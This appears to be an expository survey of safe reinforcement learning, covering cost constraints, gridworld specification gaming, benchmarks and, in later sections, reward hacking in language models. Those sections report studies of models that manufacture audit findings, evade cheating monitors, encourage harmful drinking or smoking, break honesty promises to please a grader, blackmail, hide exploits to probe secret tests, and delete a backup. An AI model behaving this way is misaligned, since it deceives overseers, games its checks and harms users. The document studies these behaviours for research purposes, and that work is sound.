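Eckel and colleagues criticise limits on expected cost because they treat rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Suppose one policy bumps something lightly once per episode, at a cost of 1, while another does harm with a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and no harm in the rest. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1, since 0.01 × 100 = 1.

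| Constraint | A light bump every episode | Harm of cost 100 in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost of at most 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most a 5% chance of any contact | Forbidden | Allowed |
| At most a 0.1% chance of a step costing over 10 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No step may cost over 10 | Allowed | Forbidden |

A probabilistic constraint can therefore make matters worse. If any contact counts as unsafe, it forbids the light bump and permits the severe harm.

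The last two constraints work only because someone gave the severe harm a cost of 100. The hospital robot's contact flag would give both events a cost of 1. The second policy would then have an expected cost of 0.01 and appear a hundred times safer than the first.

Eckel and colleagues propose measuring severity by the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, as a share of the episode. They compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. This measure suits a robot that lingers in a forbidden zone, but it would score a collision that kills someone in a single step as less severe than either path.

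### How the constraints relate

Every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

A hospital that wants at most 1% of rounds to be unsafe can set an undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per round. This budget is stricter than the 1% limit, so it can exclude policies that the hospital would accept. For example, suppose the robot gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 50 steps in 1% of rounds and is otherwise safe. It meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps per round is 0.5, which exceeds the budget.

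Mestres and colleagues used this substitute because the direct version tended to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse signal. They also discounted the cost, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. Their robot episodes have 500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at the end counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. For an intended limit of 5%, their formula would then guarantee only that the chance of an unsafe episode is below about 150%, which is true of any probability. They also give a tighter budget that restores the intended limit but makes the agent more cautious.

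Designers may instead want every episode, not just the average one, to stay within a total budget. Wachi and colleagues show that this amounts to an every-step constraint whose limit is the remaining budget. If the robot may make three contacts per round, it has one left after two. The robot can follow such a rule only if its state is augmented to track how many contacts it has already made.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a softer version by Jiang and colleagues, which penalises only episodes that go over budget. With a budget of three contacts, the first three would bring no penalty. The fourth would bring a penalty of 4λ, covering all four contacts, and each later one would add λ. This jump is harder for an agent to learn than a steady penalty for each contact.

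### Which guarantees exist

Writing a constraint does not ensure that an agent obeys it. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works on expected budgets in which the agent learns by acting. Six offer a theoretical guarantee of safety, but only one of those guarantees covers training as well as the final policy. Of ten works on every-step constraints, nine guarantee safety during training. Stricter constraints usually reduce the reward. The guarantees also depend on assumptions. For example, one method for probabilistic constraints assumes that the designers know the system's dynamics and that these are linear.

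Researchers often use methods outside the conditions of their theorems. Mestres and colleagues prove that violations stay small throughout training with high probability, but their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of trial runs and the size of each update. The robots were still safer than the theory guaranteed. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a method that stayed within its limit in every episode of two simulated navigation tasks, while the rival methods broke the limit in most episodes.

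All these guarantees take the cost function as given. If the cost function omits a harm, an agent can satisfy even the strictest guarantee while causing that harm.

### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a cost constraint with a proxy reward that was designed to differ from the true objective. A simulated robot moves on a board of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that look clean to a cheap sensor. The true objective is the number of units that reach the bin within 40 steps.

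Osei first ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and averaged 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective. The other delivered dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true objective. The sensor therefore hardly distinguishes a clean room from one where rugs cover the dirt.

A standard DQN agent trained on the sensor scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and a further 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. This agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but delivered two of the four units. Both proxy scores are only 3 points higher than a robot would get by doing nothing, because 20 squares start clean.

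Osei proves that, in this environment, the penalised events account exactly for the gap between the two objectives:

proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" means the gain in the sensor's count over the episode, and "cost" is the number of penalised events.

| What happens to a unit of dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
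| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the second agent, the totals are 3 = 2 + 1. It never covered any dirt, so the cost of 1 means that it ended the episode still carrying a unit, although Osei describes its behaviour as free of abandonment. (For the first agent, Osei gives 2 = 0 + 2. That implies a proxy score of 22 on this layout, so one of the reported figures is probably wrong.)

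The timing of the penalty may explain the abandoned unit. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the end, and the robot discounts it by 5% per step. If the robot picks up a unit at least 14 steps before the end, it gains more than it loses even if it never delivers the unit.

### Why the cleaning robot's cost worked

The identity holds because Osei designed the board and knew both ways to satisfy the sensor without using the bin. It also implies that

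proxy − 2 × cost = true − cost

The second agent therefore trained on the true objective plus a penalty for cheating, apart from discounting and some extra reward to guide exploration. Osei never gave it the true reward directly, but the cost signal supplied the same information. The simulator could calculate this cost because it tracks where the rugs are. In a real building, someone would need another sensor to detect dirt under rugs, and could use that sensor to correct the reward instead.

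Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt behind a cupboard, where the sensor cannot see it. Each unit swept there would raise the proxy by 1 without changing the true objective or the cost, so the identity would fail. Osei also derives a guarantee that, when the cost has a hard limit of K, the true score is at least the proxy gain minus K. If K is 0 and the robot sweeps all four units behind the cupboard, the formula gives a minimum of four deliveries, but the robot makes none. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on the structure of this environment.

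The agents also differed in more than the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true score fell back towards that of the first agent. The demonstrations evidently mattered, and without a test of demonstrations alone, we cannot tell how much the penalty contributed. Osei also trained and tested both agents on a single layout, so the result may not carry over to other rooms.

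### When a cost model misses a rare event

Osei's simulator detected every penalised event, but many agents have to learn what causes a cost. Shmueli and Shperberg train teams of agents mostly in a world model, which reduces the number of real trials. The agents choose actions using the model's predicted cost, and the weight λ on that cost rises whenever the real cost exceeds the limit. If λ and the policy settle, the real cost is within the limit, but Shmueli and Shperberg construct a simple case in which λ never settles.

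An agent with a cost budget of zero chooses once between two actions. The unsafe event is so rare in the model's training data that the model predicts no cost for either action.

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | Score the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ × 0 = 1 |

The agent picks the unsafe action and incurs a real cost of 1, so λ rises. But λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the scores stay the same and the agent picks the unsafe action again. This continues even after λ reaches a million. A small predicted cost would fix this. If the model predicted 0.01 for the unsafe action, that action's score would drop below zero once λ passed 100.

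The hospital robot that turns side-on through crowds has the same problem. Suppose the designers raise λ every time a nurse reports a bruise. The side contacts that cause these bruises don't trigger the contact flag, so their cost stays at zero. A higher λ increases the penalty only for contacts with the front bumper, which could give the robot even more reason to turn side-on.

In tests, the world model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall averaged 33% in a simulated battle between two teams of eight soldiers, and 35% for a running robot. A uniform shortfall does little harm, because λ responds to the real cost and can rise to compensate. But the model must still distinguish costly actions from others, and Shmueli and Shperberg say they have not yet measured how many of the rare losses in battle it predicts.

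Weighting cost too heavily can also make agents fail at their task. When λ was fixed at five times the value that weights cost and reward equally, the soldiers avoided combat and won no battles.

### Which harms benchmarks count

Researchers compare constrained methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks, each with its own cost function. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses a cost limit of 20 in its Safety Gym experiments. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, so an agent can spend about 20 steps per episode in unsafe situations and still meet the constraint. Safety-Gymnasium is larger but covers a narrow range of risks. Ji and colleagues report results for 40 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limit tasks with a single robot.

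*CRAX* has eight tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues publish the cost formula for each.

| Task | What adds to the cost | How the cost varies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and Push | Touching a solid hazard or entering a marked zone | Fixed for a touch, higher towards the centre of a round zone |
| Circle | Hazards, or leaving the arena | Fixed for leaving |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Fixed by default |
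| Height | Rising above a low ceiling | Grows with height |
| Pathway | Stepping into a marked zone, or falling | Grows with the depth of the step, fixed for a fall |
| Reach | An arm overlapping a hazard | Fixed for each hazard |
| Lift | A forbidden foot touching the floor | Fixed for each foot |

Some of these costs vary with how badly the robot breaks the rule. In Pathway, a foot halfway between the edge and the centre of a zone incurs a quarter of the cost of one at the centre. But the formula measures distance and does not represent injury.

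None of the costs depends on who or what the robot might hurt. In Push, the robot moves a block towards a goal. Only the robot's own contact with hazards counts as a cost, and the block can pass through them freely. Under an equivalent rule, a hospital robot could push a linen trolley into a patient without incurring a cost.

The constraints in the humanoid tests by Mestres and colleagues also mostly protect the robot or its posture, with limits on height, tilt and balance. The 2023 survey likewise labelled the agent as the target of most risk factors.

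In the simulated battles of Shmueli and Shperberg, the cost depends on the target, because it counts only the losses of the agents' own side. But when a battle ends with enemies still alive, the team's surviving soldiers usually count towards the cost too. A team of eight that hides until time runs out therefore has a cost of 8, the same as a team whose members all die. The cost combines harm with failure at the task, although constraints are supposed to keep the two separate.

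These benchmarks are useful for testing whether an algorithm can keep a number below a limit, and even this is hard. No method in *CRAX* was best across all tasks. In the battles, given equal experience, no method met a limit of zero casualties, and the new method met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. A method that did well would still need a cost function that represents the harm people care about.

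### Hazard analysis before modelling

Designers can look for such harms before they choose the states and actions. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the accidents that they want to prevent, work backwards to the conditions that could cause each one, and rate how serious it would be. The profiling questions in the 2023 survey have a similar purpose. For the hospital robot, part of the result might be:

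| Accident | Source | Target | Severity | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a running child | The child's movement and the robot's speed | Child | High | A person detector and the speed at impact |
| The robot nudges an abandoned carton | The blocked route | Carton | Very low | The type of object |
| The robot wedges a fire door open | Where the robot stops | Patients on the ward | Possibly fatal | The position of the door |

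The table contains all three external attributes. A designer who works from accidents to variables also finds the fire door, which one who started with the robot's existing sensors would probably miss.

However, the agent has no access to this table, so the analysis affects training only if the designers add the variables and costs. The analysis also depends on people's imagination. A team might think of rugs but not of the space behind the cupboard, and an agent can spend millions of steps searching for what the team overlooked. Designers would therefore need to repeat the analysis after training, using recordings of what the agent has learned to do.

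### Added variables and separate budgets

A person detector added to the hospital robot's state identifies the target of each contact. A force sensor measures part of the severity, but a force that is harmless to an adult can be dangerous to a baby or a patient recovering from surgery. Identifying the source still requires a causal model and a default action, as measuring counterfactual harm does.

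Once the state distinguishes people from objects, the hospital can set a separate limit on contact with each. It might allow one contact with an object per round, but only one with a person in 10,000 rounds. Nudging a carton would then not count towards the limit for people, and nobody would have to decide how many contacts with cartons are as bad as one with a child.

A limit that low is hard to train for, because the robot may go through thousands of rounds without a relevant event. The cost model could then miss such events altogether, as in the counterexample. Designers would probably have to stage many near-collisions in a simulator, and what the robot learned about real children would be only as accurate as the simulation.

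Detectors also make mistakes, and training may make a small error larger. If the detector recognises 90% of the people whom the robot touches, there are about 1.1 actual contacts for each recorded one. If the robot then learns to approach people from an angle at which the detector recognises only 10%, there are ten actual contacts for each recorded one, and the robot can exceed its budget while appearing to stay within it.

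### Constraints learned from people

Designers can infer a cost function from people who already behave safely, instead of writing one themselves. If nurses steer the robot a metre away from patients but only ten centimetres from cartons, their driving is evidence of which contacts matter more. Designers can therefore recover part of the target and severity without anyone assigning numbers to them.

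*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tests a method of this kind, called SafeQIL, in simulation. In one task, two competing methods reduced the cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the baseline's reward, and SafeQIL offered a much better trade-off. In another, a competing method reduced the cost by 64% and earned a reward of 0.76. SafeQIL reduced the cost by about 30 percentage points more, but its reward was −0.62, so an agent that learns caution from examples can become too cautious to do its task well.

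Demonstrations do not show a robot why people avoid something. Nurses may stay out of a corridor because patients sleep there or because the lift is slow, and the data can look the same in both cases. Demonstrations also contain little information about emergencies that the nurses never faced. If the nurses slow down for children the robot cannot detect, the data show only that they sometimes slow down for no visible reason.

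People can also label whole episodes as safe or unsafe. *TraCeS* (2025) describes a method that uses such labels to estimate which steps broke the constraint. A supervisor who saw a child get hurt can mark that episode as unsafe without writing a formula. But if the robot's records do not distinguish the contact that hurt the child from other contacts, the method can only rate them all as equally unsafe, much as the reward averages out a supervisor's scores.

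### Published reward documentation

Designers can also publish the reward and cost functions, along with what each variable stands for and which harms they considered or left out. Human readers can then recover the source, target and severity of a harm. For example, they can learn whether a penalty of −1,000 stands for harm to a child or to a vase.

Such documentation is often incomplete, as the audit of driving rewards found. When researchers publish the details, outsiders can find mistakes. Osei's printed totals show that the second cleaning robot left a unit of dirt behind, and the formulas in *CRAX* show that a block can pass through hazards without incurring a cost.

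Documentation is mainly useful for letting people outside the project object in time. If the hospital published that its robot's contact flag does not distinguish people from objects, and that the limit is one contact in five rounds, a nurse on the children's ward could ask for a better sensor before the robot made its first delivery there. Documentation does not change what the agent learns, however, and it cannot include harms that nobody noticed. It can also become outdated when the designers retrain the agent or move it to a different building.

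## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

When a company trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, an action is an answer and the reward is a score for that answer. The text can give much more information than the hospital robot's contact flag. Users may mention that they are fifteen, or that they drink to get through the day, so the state often shows who could come to harm. Whether the model learns to protect these users depends largely on how its answers are scored.

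### How a harm category becomes a score

Suppose a company's policy staff write that its chatbot must not encourage dangerous drinking, and that people with liver disease are at particular risk. Training requires a numerical score for every answer the model might give, so someone has to turn this policy into a way of scoring answers.

One way is to show annotators pairs of answers and ask which is better. They see only the conversation, so they have to guess whether the user will drink more as a result. Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that predicts the annotators' choices. The usual formula is

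P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. Suppose nine annotators in ten prefer a warm answer that approves of a drink, and the tenth prefers a cautious one because the user mentioned liver disease. The formula fits these choices best when the warm answer scores ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. The tenth annotator may think that the warm answer could kill someone, but the comparison records only a preference and drops the severity. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models also learn to raise such scores with features that annotators tend to approve of, such as an authoritative tone.

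Developers can instead ask annotators only whether an answer is harmful, train a separate cost model on these labels and set a limit on the cost. But if the only labels are "harmful" and "not harmful", the model can assign the same cost to advice that leads to a hangover as to advice that leads to liver failure.

A language model can also act as the judge, often scoring with a rubric (a list of criteria). A rubric can keep more of the original policy, including a separate criterion for people with liver disease. Wahi points out that the result still depends on how the judge interprets the criteria, so scoring can fail because the rubric omits a requirement or because the judge misapplies one. In one production system, revising a prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in identifying defects stayed the same.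 Only the prompt changed, not the model, but reinforcement learning with the same judge would presumably favour the same vocabulary.

When developers train language models on code and mathematics, they often set the reward with a program that checks the answer. A harm that the program does not test for has no effect on the reward.

### An auditor that manufactured alarming findings

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where a language model learned to exploit a reward based on a judgement about harm. They trained the model as an auditor, which questions another model to find out whether that model behaves in concerning ways. Researchers rather than policy staff wrote the scoring method, but the problem could arise with either.

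The researchers first rewarded the auditor for how concerning the results were, using a score derived from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on target models in whose instructions they had planted a hidden behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

A transcript can be concerning because the target model is at fault or because the auditor contrived the result. The first reward apparently captured how severe a finding was but not its source, which is one of the external attributes in the 2023 survey.

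Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. The auditor, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. This fix relied on knowing which targets had a planted behaviour. In a real audit nobody knows this in advance, so the value of the training depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones.

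Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that if the reward includes a penalty each time an automated monitor flags cheating, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore become useless later. Their alternative confines what the model learns from flagged answers to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect.

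### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (April 2026) tested what happens when the reward is user satisfaction and some users like advice that harms them later. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three times in each of three environments.

A language model acted as the judge and predicted how each simulated user would rate an answer from 1 to 10. Half of the users were "gameable". The judge's instructions for one of them described a user who would like to drink and wanted a reason to justify it. The other users' ratings roughly matched the true objective, which was to give advice that would benefit the user in the long run or, on political topics, a balanced answer.

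In one example, a 23-year-old who wants to work in fashion asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies that it would be foolish not to try. When a new parent asks more cautiously about smoking and stress, the chatbot suggests healthier ways to relax.

A second judge rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or, on political topics, agreed with the user. The measure of exploitation was the average rating for gameable users minus the average for other users, taken at the point in training where this difference was highest. The table's last column shows the rank correlation between this peak difference and model size.

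| Environment | Chatbot's role | Sign that a user is gameable | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | Notes on the user's character | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drinking | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant | Writing style | Encouraging a harmful activity that is new to the user | +0.81 |
| Political QA | General assistant | Writing style | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

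Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. The political result is the least certain, because leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation between model size and exploitation to 0.12. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how severe the exploitation was but did not report what share of the models learned to exploit users.

None of the rewards directly required harm. Answers with cautious phrases or refusals tended to earn less in all three environments, and suggestions to see a professional tended to earn less in the two advice settings. Training therefore discouraged precautions, much as a reward for speed would remove the hospital robot's pauses at blind corners. But asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings, so a model could please a gameable user without endorsing the drink or the cigarette. The harmfulness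 of an answer explained only 5% of the variation in reward in Therapy Talk, but 65% in Political QA.

These environments also complicate the advice to add missing information to the state. The hospital robot could not protect children because it could not recognise them. In Action Advice, larger models seem to have been better at recognising people who wanted validation, and used this to exploit them because doing so increased their reward.

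### Where safety training helped

To find out why larger models did better in Therapy Talk, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two base models with 7 billion parameters. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to be a safe, helpful assistant. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all.

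Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training protects users in this environment, and that size alone does not. This seems likely, although chat models have also learned to follow instructions, which may help them stay in the role of a therapist. The researchers did not train base models in the other two environments, where larger chat models did worse, so we don't know whether safety training reduced the harm there, increased it or made no difference.

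Their explanation is that a model can learn only from answers it gives. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-rated ones more likely. With their settings, a model gives about 1,500 answers to gameable users in one run. If its initial chance of encouraging harm is 1 in 1,000 per answer, it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once, and training can then reinforce that answer. If the initial chance is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer falls to 1.5%. Safety training could protect users by making harmful answers this rare.

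The protection can also fail during training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of its training run in Therapy Talk. Exploitation then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest Qwen models. This model and the two larger Qwen models all started with a gap of zero, so a test before training would not have distinguished them.

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. The pattern resembled Therapy Talk's only when they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at responding to an explicit warning and at picking up a hint that flattery will work.

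All the users were simulated, and the predicted ratings depend heavily on which language model makes them. When Eshuijs and colleagues had another model predict the ratings, its predictions were within one point of the original ones on only 12% of answers. Judgements of harm were more consistent, at 82%. The three researchers rated some answers themselves and found more harm in the two advice settings than the automatic judge did, so the study may understate how harmful the advice was.

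### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

So far, "exploit" has described behaviour, and it does not imply that a chatbot wants a high rating. In 2022 Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on attainable utility preservation, argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. Reward changes the agent during training, but the resulting agent need not value reward or even have a concept of it.

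The basic learning rule shows why this is possible:

change in parameters ∝ (r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here y is the model's answer to the prompt x, r is the reward for that answer and r̄ is the average reward for comparable answers. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. The reward determines how far and which way the parameters move, but it is not part of the text the model reads. If flattering answers get higher rewards, the rule strengthens whatever produced them, which could be a habit of agreeing with people.

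In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that its designers rewarded. Running right had earned the same reward during training.

Turner's argument shows that an agent need not pursue reward, but some agents still might. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its users behave identically while the grader rewards what users want, so the team had to create a disagreement between the grader and users.

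They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what people and graders prefer and never how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate them. In its simplest form, the measure is

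(rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when the grader prefers the alternative)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one each to please the grader, the users and the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

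They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The documents described either a grader that rewards task completion and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
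|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The earlier version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion, and the later version's were almost 70 times as high. The later version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed honesty would earn reward.

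The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 programming evaluations, more strongly in some than in others. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the developer's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply respond more to any document.

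Højmark and colleagues also summarise evidence from inside models. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed the representation's influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So at least in that model, some of the reward came from behaviour that depended on representing the grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training does not always produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which were mostly programming.

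### Traits that spread without a reward

A trait can become more common even if the reward function does not depend on it and reward is not one of the model's goals. Suppose the reward for answering a factual question depends only on whether the answer is correct, and one round of training multiplies the share of correct answers by 1.2 and the share of wrong ones by 0.8.

| Answer | Share before | Share after |
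|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 16% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 24% |

Flattery rises from 50% to 52% of answers because it was more common among the correct ones. If training continued until only correct answers remained, in the same proportions, it would reach 60%. Biologists describe the same process in natural selection with the Price equation. When each answer's traits are fixed and the growth factors average 1, the equation is

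change in average trait = Cov(growth factor, trait)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind, in which the reward function was the same in every run. Traits that correlated positively with reward spread, and traits that correlated negatively declined.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They want measurements to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread, so that developers can address the cause of a harmful trait.

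Reward-seeking is a trait that could also spread in this way. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours it. For example, if there are 100 equally common kinds of task and each has its own trick, the model practises each trick on only 1% of its tasks, but working out what the grader rewards may help with all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, though it fits the rise in the o3 run.

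### What "the reward the agent optimises" can mean

The training algorithm optimises the reward. In the theorems about small MDPs, "the agent" usually means the policy that the algorithm finds, so it is accurate enough to say that the agent optimises the reward. For a trained language model, that statement describes how developers produced the model but doesn't establish what the model pursues, which may be the intended task, a habit that earned reward, or a grader's approval.

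The difference matters when developers correct a reward, for example by penalising answers that encourage drinking. A model with a general habit of agreeing with people may stop agreeing about alcohol but still agree about gambling, while a reward-seeking model may stop only where it expects a grader to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training can change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in a particular setting without changing its underlying preferences. The model's behaviour would then be hard to predict in use, when nobody is grading it.

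A reward-seeking model also acts on the reward it believes it will get, which may differ from the one its developers wrote. In the promise test, the documents changed the model's behaviour even though no grader had changed. A flawed reward also does not always produce the harm it permits, as with the larger chat models in Therapy Talk. Reading the reward function therefore shows what training encourages, but someone still has to test what the model learned.

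### What incident reports can show

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to the magazine *Fortune*. Such reports can include details that a formal problem leaves out, such as who was harmed and how seriously. They are good evidence that a type of misbehaviour happens outside experiments. But calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents nobody noticed.

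We also can't learn from the count how the developers rewarded these agents in training. To trace a harm to a mismatch between risk and reward, an investigator would need a description of the reward in each case, so they could check whether it omitted the harm, gave it too little weight, or relied on a measure that stopped working under optimisation. Without that description, a report can establish that the harm happened, but not that a mismatch caused it.

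Hu and colleagues state that reward hacking has caused real-world incidents, and link to OpenAI's technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They may be right, but similar behaviour can have other causes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) distinguishes a flawed training reward from an incomplete instruction to a deployed agent. For example, if a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only backup, the request may have been too vague, regardless of the reward used in training.

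The behaviour may also come from a different stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this stage causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models. They found that a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test came largely from the model that had written the examples. For some sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. An investigator who looked only at Gemini's own reward would miss this cause.

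Even obvious cheating may be weak evidence about the training reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. The model tried to game a grader, but the tests belonged to METR's evaluation, so the case does not show which training tasks, if any, had encouraged this behaviour.

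Reports are more useful if they include the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Belenky and colleagues cite results for language models that judged whether an agent had cheated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judges caught 62% of cheating when they read the reasoning and 44% when they saw only the actions. However, written reasoning does not prove a motive, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

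The developer could test the explanation more directly by running the same task on versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the agent misbehaved in 2% of runs both times, the reward probably did not cause the behaviour. If the share rose from 2% to 20%, the developer could then search the training records for similar behaviour and see what reward it earned. Retraining with a corrected reward would provide even stronger evidence. Outsiders cannot do any of this unless the developer gives them access to the earlier versions and the training records.
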